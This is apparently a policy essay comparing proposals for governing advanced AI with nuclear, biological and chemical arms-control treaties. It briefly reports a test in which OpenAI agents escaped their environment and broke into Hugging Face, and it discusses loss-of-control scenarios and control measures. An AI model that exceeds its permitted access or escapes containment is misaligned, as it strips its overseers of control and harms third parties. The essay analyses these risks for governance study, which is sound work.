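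Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger justification for "extraordinary" restrictions, though they do not rule out all restrictions. They consider a restriction more extraordinary if it responds to predicted rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on superintelligence would respond to predicted harm, but a ban by treaty need not bypass normal lawmaking, since the US Senate would have to consent to it. Supporters would also argue that a ban does not burden people who are not responsible, because a company that loses control of its own model is responsible for the harm.

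Narayanan and Kapoor are not persuaded by estimates that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Insurers can price car accidents from records of past accidents, but no such record exists for AI, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because its true probability may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Until research does the same for AI, they say, a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But measuring an asteroid does not make it more dangerous, whereas some of the evidence about AI may come only from building more capable systems, which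 could increase the risk.

They acknowledge that their own advice carries a risk. Open-weight models and competition between developers would help if AI is a normal technology, but would make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Harm before anyone uses the system

The use-based argument assumes that people will learn how a system behaves before they trust it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it more important work.

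The Hugging Face break-in did not follow this pattern, because it happened while the developer was still testing. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that their original essay had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But they maintained that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, and that this behaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks.

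Others who doubt that machines are going rogue put more of the blame on OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that the company had sidelined basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident. Kaplan points out that OpenAI had disabled protections and told the program to pursue advanced attacks. After the program escaped, it finished its task and reported the results.

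These are good reasons to blame OpenAI, but they do not justify a rule that covers only malicious use. OpenAI did not intend to harm Hugging Face, and there was no malicious customer to prosecute. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want developers to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they govern themselves. If that liability were strict, as it is for blasting rock, the rule would be hazard-based. Kaplan also wants independent experts to test and approve at least the more powerful systems, which goes beyond restricting how people use them.

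Liability does not help if the damage is more than any company could pay for. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the same defences work against misaligned AI as against criminals, since a well-protected power grid resists both. They add that defenders will have their own AI, including AI that helps detect deception by other systems. This argument is persuasive if the misaligned system is about as capable as the people and machines defending against it. If it is much more capable, the defenders' AI must be both powerful and trustworthy, and Scher and colleagues doubt that it would be.

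Resilience helps against harm that crosses borders because a country can protect its own hospitals without anyone else's agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect accidents to do most of their damage locally, which gives each government a reason to prevent them. They exclude military AI from their analysis and compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, did not set off an arms race. But the Chernobyl reactor spread contamination well beyond the Soviet Union, and an AI agent with internet access can reach another country more easily than fallout can. Narayanan and Kapoor say that international cooperation must play an important role, but their main proposals are domestic.

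### Keeping powerful AI from hostile actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats malicious people as a major danger but still argues for restricting the technology. Dan Hendrycks runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, which are less predictable than great powers and so harder to deter. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. With step-by-step help from AI, a similar group might do far more damage.

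Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict a dual-use technology if it could cause catastrophic harm and helps attackers more than defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the balance between attack and defence matters, but they expect AI that finds software flaws to favour defenders, who can fix the flaws first. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that power grids and water systems may run for years with known flaws, because operators cannot interrupt the service or the software's maker has gone out of business. They also say that developing a cure takes longer than releasing a pathogen. The two sides have since moved closer on cybersecurity. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan thought it plausible that AI agents would upset the balance, and wanted urgent action to help defenders.

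Export controls are one of the main tools that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. An end-user control restricts who may receive an item, and an end-use control restricts what the recipient may do with it. They want chips to go to legitimate actors for legitimate purposes, and would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. The scheme would work as follows:

1. A seller applies for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Firms with a good record might be exempt if they report every resale or move.
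2. Officers visit data centres to check that the chips are still there, with help from cameras that show signs of tampering. If a firm in Singapore bought chips legally and secretly sent them on to China, the count would come up short.
3. Violators face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments. Officers also verify the disposal of chips that an owner declares broken or obsolete, so that nobody can quietly resell them.

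Changes to the chips' built-in software could help the inspectors. A chip can estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to travel from several known places. That is usually enough to identify the country, and a chip in the wrong country could switch itself off. Hendrycks and colleagues say such features would reduce smuggling but would not end it.

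Controls of this kind, like the US chip framework of January 2025, consider both hazard and intent. Buyers must show a legitimate purpose to get a licence, so the authorities can act without evidence of a plot. But buyers can lie, and inspectors who count chips do not learn what anyone is computing on them.

Chip controls also do nothing to stop someone who obtains a finished model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but not the best foreign intelligence services. They think stopping those services could take years and would deprive companies of foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They think public release could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival power, because nobody can recall a published model. They therefore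 suggest an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. That rule would be hazard-based, because it would apply even to a university that only wanted to help vaccine researchers.

For models that stay on a company's servers, they propose know-your-customer checks. A virologist who had proved her identity and need could get answers that the company would refuse to give an anonymous account. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model lacks context, because the company can check who is asking without giving the model the customer's private data.

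Narayanan and Kapoor call chip export controls a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree, but think they do little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution. They want it to buy time for governments to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The remaining dispute is over how much time it would buy and whether restrictions would distract governments from using that time.

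### A trusted developer who loses control

End-user controls offer no protection against a trusted user who makes a mistake. A respected American company could pass every check on its identity and purpose, buy its chips legally and then train a model it could not control. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a process in which AI systems take over AI research completely and each generation designs the next. They write that losing control would be "highly likely and the default" if people started this process at full speed, even with the best existing protections.

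Hendrycks and colleagues recommend isolating such systems from the internet, monitoring them closely and having people review their work, but they admit that competition between countries could lead governments to neglect these precautions. Internationally, they rely on deterrence. A state that raced for dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in extreme cases, attacking its data centres. The rivals would have reason to do this whether the project succeeded or its developers lost control, so the developers' good intentions would not protect it. They therefore judge great powers by what they build, even though they judge terrorists largely by who they are.

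This resembles the provision in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty that lets states attack a superintelligence project, but here no agreed text defines what is forbidden. Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium would fail because militaries want the dangerous capabilities and nobody could verify that others had stopped. Even so, they want rivals to agree on inspections and on which projects are threatening. They expect cooperation against terrorism to be easier, since China gains nothing if terrorists obtain its chips.

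### Expertise and incentives

Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of licensing developers because the best protections can change every year and most government agencies lack the expertise to identify them. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its AI to cause significant harm, and let the developer work out how to prevent this. The government would still test the protections, partly because much knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is secret. This approach seems the best use of the argument from expertise, because it draws on what developers know without relying on their goodwill.

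Developers may also have commercial reasons to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, known for its caution, came out ahead. Cruise, a more aggressive company, was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so its failure is better evidence for supervising developers than for trusting them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market pressure worked less well for social media, whose harms are hard to trace to a particular product. It could be equally hard to trace an epidemic to a chatbot's advice.

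Some leading developers are asking for more outside scrutiny. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked AI companies in September 2026 to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, called the fears overblown. Altman and Amodei were also due to brief the UN Security Council on AI and international security.

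If developers know their systems best, Amodei's request is a reason not to rely on developers alone. Kaplan is more suspicious and says that claims about the power of Anthropic's Mythos model were useful publicity before a stock-market listing. But a company that exaggerated a danger for publicity would also need outside checks.

### Speed and sovereignty

The US government makes the most prominent case for leaving AI to national law. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He also said that bureaucracies and centralized control would stand in the way of a brighter future. He preferred updating existing rules for particular uses and industries, so that companies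 could predict what the law would require.

He also appealed to sovereignty, which he defined as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the administration offered other countries American AI they could build on while keeping sensitive data within their borders. At the UN that September, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

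National action has the advantage of speed, because a government can regulate its own companies without waiting for a rival to agree. Trump has said his administration already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Roytburg gives examples of that power: the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration stalled the release of Mythos. However, Narayanan and Kapoor, who also prefer domestic policy to nonproliferation, cite the designation as a worrying example of government control. They say normal American lawmaking is slow, and that even measures supported by both sides of the AI debate, such as transparency and auditing requirements, had led to no concrete federal action when they wrote. The executive can act faster partly because it can avoid the legislative process.

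National law can deal with a mistaken developer if it requires tests or precautions before harm occurs. Prosecutors alone cannot do this, because they can act only when someone has broken an existing law. Trump has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and compared people who warn about it to people who warned about global warming. He did not explain in either remark how a careful company would keep control of a system more capable than its staff.

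The argument from sovereignty is weakest when harm crosses borders. If rules should reflect the needs of the people they protect, people in one country have a reasonable interest in what companies elsewhere build. MeriTalk's *Klein U.S. Pushing Performance-Based AI Regulations Abroad* reports that Klein, a US official, said technology made in the United States must follow American rules, and that exporting it could encourage allies to regulate in a similar way. This only partly addresses the problem. It might spread good practice, but it would give the importing country no say in how an American company trained the model.

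Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more open to international law. He thinks treaties and sanctions can address some malicious uses of AI, as they have for nuclear and chemical weapons. But he says a global regulator is unlikely to work because no major power will give up capabilities that its adversaries are pursuing. He also says that trying to remove one existential risk can create another, such as war. He wants governments, companies and professional bodies to stay in constant contact and develop shared norms. This could alert well-meaning developers to mistakes made elsewhere, but it could not force any developer to stop.

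One can also oppose slowing down without believing that AI is easy to control. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. On this view, AI is so unusual that the West must keep control over AI's direction and must not slow its own defences while adversaries improve their attacks. That is a reason to want a Western lead over hostile states, but if developers cannot yet control the most capable systems, the lead might only determine which country loses control first.

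## What nuclear treaties regulate

Supporters of international AI control often cite nuclear law as a precedent. Miotti appeals to the record of non-proliferation, and Belfield would model an AI agency on the IAEA. Nuclear rules apply on different grounds. Some depend on the object, others on what its owner intends to do with it, and the rules on reactor accidents leave nearly all control to national governments. The plan that went furthest towards regulating the hazard itself dates from 1946, and states never adopted it.

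### The 1946 plan for international ownership

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Reactors turn some of the other uranium into plutonium. Both enriched uranium and plutonium can be used in a power station or a bomb, so a country that can make its own reactor fuel has taken many of the steps towards a weapon.

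In early 1946 the US State Department asked a group of consultants how the world might deal with this. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led the group. Its members included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), is also named after Dean Acheson, the official whose committee they advised.

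The consultants considered a system in which each country would run its own nuclear industry, promise not to make bombs and admit inspectors, but they decided that inspection alone would fail. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, explains that inspectors would have had to follow the material from the mine to the finished product and work out the intent behind each operation. The consultants also doubted that an agency that only policed others would attract good scientists, and they thought that without its own research it would soon be unable to recognize new routes to a bomb.

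The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international agency own and run all dangerous nuclear operations, including uranium mining. If only the agency may mine uranium, an inspector who finds anyone else mining it does not need to determine what the uranium is for, because "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal". This rule is as purely hazard-based as any proposed for a major technology.

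*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divides nuclear activities into dangerous and safe ones. An activity is dangerous if it solves, or with small changes could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning them into a weapon. The report assigns uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives to an international agency. It leaves medical tracers and small research reactors open to anyone. It also lets anyone operate some power reactors, under light supervision, if they run on "denatured" material that could not readily be used in a bomb. The report estimates that a country diverting the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

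They warned that the boundary would move as the science changed, and it did. The United States later disclosed that in 1962 it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which many people had thought unsuitable for bombs. Part of the boundary proved unreliable even though the people who drew it were leading experts who had helped invent the technology.

As a precedent for AI, the plan supports Hendrycks and colleagues' case for tracking chips, which aims at hostile actors, more directly than it supports a ban on systems that might escape a well-meaning developer. The consultants feared that a government would deliberately make bombs, and they chose a hazard-based rule because it would expose hostile intentions early, without anyone having to prove them.

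### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept international control of dangerous activities but added punishments for violators, and he insisted that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed sanctions, which they considered unworkable. They saw their plan as a warning system, because a government that seized the agency's plants would need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs, and other countries could respond in that time. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months.

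Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then agree on how to check compliance. Under the American plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspection while the United States still had a monopoly. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. Ten of the UN commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks then stalled, and the UN suspended them in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

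The hazard-based part of the plan was not the main obstacle. A scientific committee of the UN commission found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. Wu criticizes the American side for relying too heavily on the plan's technical design and paying little attention to what the Soviet Union would need from an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports a similar reading by Boudreaux and colleagues. They think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They also think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

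Still, a rule against possessing something dangerous must at some point apply to those who already possess it. The Baruch Plan had to address this problem, and the treaty that eventually succeeded, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely postponed it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, clause by clause

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), dates from 1968 and leaves the nuclear industry under national control. It has eleven articles, and the important ones apply under quite different conditions.

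Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices" to anyone, or to help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The definition depends on the date of a country's first nuclear explosion, not on hazard or intent. The treaty therefore allows France to have nuclear warheads but forbids Germany to, although the warheads would be equally destructive in either country and neither plans to start a war. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no deadline.

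Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains its clearest hazard-based rule. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. This was a real restriction in the 1960s, because engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. The negotiators did not try to separate peaceful devices from weapons, because a device built for digging could also be used to attack. Under Article V, countries that gave up such devices would get the benefits of peaceful explosions from the nuclear-weapon states at low cost. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred peaceful explosions at home, but the promised service for other countries never developed.

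Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that a state respects Articles I and II. The article does not mention enrichment, and the United States has at times denied that a specific right to enrich exists, but the treaty does not prohibit enrichment or limit its level. Whether an enrichment plant is lawful therefore depends on its purpose. It may make reactor fuel under safeguards (the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts material), but it may not make material for a bomb.

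Article III requires those safeguards on all nuclear material in a non-nuclear state's peaceful activities. This leaves a gap because the treaty bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses, such as submarine reactors. The IAEA's standard agreement therefore lets a country withdraw material from normal safeguards to power a submarine, even if the material is enriched enough for a bomb. A rule based purely on hazard would keep that material under inspection.

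Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never defines "manufacture", so it is unclear how close a country may come to building a bomb. William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in July 1968 how the United States interpreted the term. Under his interpretation, now known as the Foster criteria, facts showing that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would making a component that had no use except in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium or stockpiling it for a peaceful programme would be allowed as long as it was under safeguards.

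The treaty bans a finished device regardless of its purpose, but before the device is finished, lawyers have to consider purpose. The component test makes this easier, because a part with only one possible use is good evidence of what its owner intends. Such a part would be harder to find in a general-purpose AI model.

### India's "peaceful" explosion

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its word. Canada had warned India three years earlier that it would treat any nuclear explosion as a breach, and after the test it ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

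India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Article II did not apply. If India had joined, the argument about purpose would have been irrelevant. Under the intent-based promise, Canada and the United States had to dispute India's account of its own motives, with little hope of settling the matter. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, acknowledged in 1997, 23 years after the explosion, that the device was a bomb.

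The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines require a buyer to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive, even one it calls peaceful. This is probably the best evidence in nuclear law for preferring a hazard-based rule, since governments tried an intent-based rule first and changed it after it failed.

But most countries gave up almost nothing by renouncing peaceful nuclear explosions, which had little commercial value. Nuclear power was valuable, and governments kept regulating it by purpose. Some scholars think this was a mistake. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022) cites critics who argue that sharing peaceful nuclear technology has led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. A ban on training general-purpose AI models would require countries to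 give up far more than the ban on peaceful explosions did, and the nuclear treaties offer no example of states accepting such a sacrifice.

### How safeguards work

The consultants of 1946 had thought inspection would require officials to judge intent. The IAEA avoids much of this difficulty by counting material. In a country with a full safeguards agreement, the process goes roughly as follows:

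1. The government declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each facility.
2. The operator divides the facility into accounting areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one.
3. Inspectors check the records against the material itself. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge.
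5. About once a year, the operator takes a full physical inventory, and the inspectors compare it with the books.
6. If the IAEA cannot verify that nothing has gone missing, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

To judge how much missing material matters, IAEA inspectors use a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb after losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or more).

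Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel begins the year with 200.0 kg of plutonium. It receives 150.0 kg and ships out 140.0 kg in finished fuel, so according to its records it should have 200.0 + 150.0 − 140.0 = 210.0 kg. The physical inventory is 209.2 kg. The difference, 0.8 kg, is called material unaccounted for. If the measurements have a standard error of 0.7 kg, a gap of 0.8 kg is ordinary. A gap of 8 kg would be more than eleven times the standard error, and the inspectors would want an explanation.

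The method works less well in very large plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Shortfalls can also occur without theft. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up in the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan. Inspectors therefore rely heavily on cameras, seals and more frequent measurements as well as the annual balance.

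The standard agreement requires inspectors to detect diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so the country must account for any missing material, and inspectors do not have to discover where it went. Nuclear law therefore permits activities according to their purpose but enforces this with a check that mostly does not depend on purpose. This is possible because every bomb needs kilograms of a rare material. Belfield and others hope that advanced chips could play the same role for AI.

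Accounting also cannot show what a country will do with its enriched uranium next year, even when it shows that none is missing.

### Iran

Iran is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has always called its nuclear programme peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized weapons programme until 2003. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA says Iran has 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that bomb-makers prefer. This stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said the stockpile would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this does not mean Iran has one.

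The dispute is largely about whether Iran has decided to build a weapon. Power reactors like Iran's run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, so producing it at 60% looks suspicious. But this doesn't prove that Iran has made that decision, and in March 2025 the US intelligence agencies still judged that it was not building a weapon. Someone who regulates by capability would say Iran had already gone too far, while someone who regulates by intent would have to wait for better evidence, perhaps until it was too late to act.

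Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed for fifteen years to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to stockpile no more than 300 kg of it. These limits were hazard-based, since inspectors could check them with instruments without judging whether Iranian officials were sincere. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was complying until the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. The deal suggests that states can add verifiable hazard-based limits to an intent-based treaty, though these limits lasted only as long as the bargain behind them.

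In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The day before the attacks began, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. As of November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

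Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reported that 21 of the 35 countries on the IAEA's board voted in June 2026 to demand access, with Russia, China and Niger opposed. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that by November the agency had gone almost a year and a half without continuity of knowledge over the highly enriched uranium. The only inspections that quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

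Diplomacy has not restored the inspections either. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that a memorandum signed in June gave Iran and the United States 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they made too little progress. In early December, Iran's foreign minister said his country was still willing to negotiate if the United States was sincere.

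Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant inspectors access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran replies that it cannot discuss inspections while the US president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities again. It has also raised concerns about the confidentiality of what inspectors learn, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's programme. These arguments may be an excuse, but they point to a real problem for any agreement that combines inspections with a threat of force, as Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty does. An attacker can use a list of declared facilities to choose targets, so a government that expects an attack has a reason to stop declaring them. The earlier strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, but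 also reduced what the world knows about Iran's uranium.

### The treaties on accidents

In all these cases, the danger is that a government will use nuclear material as a weapon. Separate, much less strict treaties cover reactor accidents.

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, only after alarms at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months, states had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident releases radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety, the state where it happened must promptly notify the IAEA and the countries that could be affected, whether or not anyone was at fault. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply the data other governments need to protect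 people.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and covers civilian nuclear power stations on land. Each country must license its plants, give them a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy, assess their safety and prepare for emergencies. The operator has the main responsibility for safety. Every three years, governments write reports on their own performance and question one another about them at a review meeting. The convention has no international inspectors or penalties. If a plant is unsafe and its owner cannot upgrade it, the country should close it as soon as practically possible, but may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when choosing the date.

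After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have pushed countries to bring old plants closer to the standards for new ones. The United States and Russia, among others, opposed it, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration. Even after Chernobyl and Fukushima, governments would not let an international body decide whether their reactors were safe enough.

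Both conventions are hazard-based but leave safety decisions to national regulators. Someone who wants careful AI developers to answer to national law could reasonably cite the Convention on Nuclear Safety as a precedent.

### Which half resembles loss of control

Loss of control of an AI system resembles the Chernobyl accident in its causes. No one wants it, and it would likely result from poor design, a hurried test or a misunderstanding of how the system behaves. Trager, who also makes this comparison, notes that the Chernobyl reactor's designers seem to have put efficiency ahead of safety, and he expects competition to tempt AI developers to do the same.

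The accident conventions, however, depend on regulators knowing fairly well what makes a reactor safe, and on countries being able to survive a failure and learn from it. These conditions may not hold for the most capable AI. Chernobyl forced hundreds of thousands of people from their homes, but engineers studied what went wrong and modified the remaining reactors of the same type. National licensing, peer review and prompt notification would be a sensible model for AI if its failures are similar. But if a single failure could be irreversible, as Scher and colleagues believe, reports every three years would be far too weak.

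Supporters of a ban therefore take their reason from the part of nuclear law that deals with accidents and their methods from the part that deals with weapons. The two are compatible because a developer that loses control of a model by accident still trained it deliberately, and inspectors could look for the training run as they look for uranium enrichment. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent only for the methods.

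A closer precedent for the whole combination is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It prohibits all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water, including peaceful ones, and one of its stated aims was to stop radioactive contamination. In 1954, fallout from the miscalculated Castle Bravo test had contaminated Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. States thus banned an activity partly because of the unintended harm it caused. But a ban on superintelligence would lack three advantages of the test ban: the fallout was already measurable, other countries could usually detect a violation from a distance, and the nuclear powers could continue testing underground.

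### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Afina and Lewis (2023) reject the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an essay for the think tank Chatham House. They point out that nuclear weapons require special materials that leave measurable traces, so inspectors can expose a secret programme from a tiny sample, whereas AI is mostly software that many people can copy. They conclude that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI, and recommend an approach closer to drug regulation, in which companies release products in stages after audits and risk assessments. Drug regulation is largely hazard-based, since manufacturers have to show that a medicine is safe enough whatever their motives. Afina and Lewis object mainly to nuclear-style verification, and their argument leaves open whether AI rules should depend on intent.

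In 2023, Afina and Lewis also saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided evidence of unintended harm, though it was far from a catastrophe.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that nuclear technology has a clear line between civilian and military use and AI has none. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, whereas no such step separates a peaceful AI model from a harmful one. The contrast is useful but overstated, because some countries extract plutonium for civilian fuel, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can be adapted to enrich it for bombs. The line is clear only where governments have agreed to stay well away from it, by buying their fuel abroad or accepting an enrichment limit like Iran's 3.67%. Negotiators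 would have to create a similar line for AI, and they do not yet have a measure as informative as the percentage of uranium-235.

Klyman and Piliero note that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Nuclear programmes began within governments, so treaty negotiators could assume that states controlled the technology. An AI treaty would require governments to restrain private companies as well as themselves.

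Hatz replies that critics misunderstand how researchers use the analogy. In the works she reviewed, researchers use nuclear history to find concepts for describing rivalry, identify policies that are likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to be much like uranium, and learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives less support to citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that a ban on superintelligence would work, because that argument depends on similarities between AI and nuclear technology.

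Trager makes a more practical case for copying part of the nuclear system. For autonomous weapons, he suggests letting a few powerful states keep the technology in return for stopping its spread, with security guarantees for states that give it up. He thinks this is more realistic than a complete ban because arms control rarely limits powerful states. That may be right for weapons that a government uses deliberately, but if a system's own developers cannot control it, this arrangement would leave the danger with the states most likely to build one.

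Klyman and Piliero prefer restricting behaviour to restricting the technology itself. They cite the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves, and suggest that states could similarly warn one another of large training runs. They also mention the Biological Weapons Convention as a possible model, although it has no inspection agency.

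## What the biological and chemical weapons treaties regulate

Almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Each treaty bans a whole class of weapon rather than the items on a list. A vaccine factory and a germ-weapons factory can grow the same bacteria in the same tanks, so the negotiators made legality depend on purpose. This test, called the general purpose criterion, is probably the most ambitious intent-based rule in arms control. Only the chemical treaty provides for inspectors to check compliance.

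### The general purpose criterion

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the ban is therefore not absolute. A laboratory can keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it could not justify a tonne of dried spores that way.

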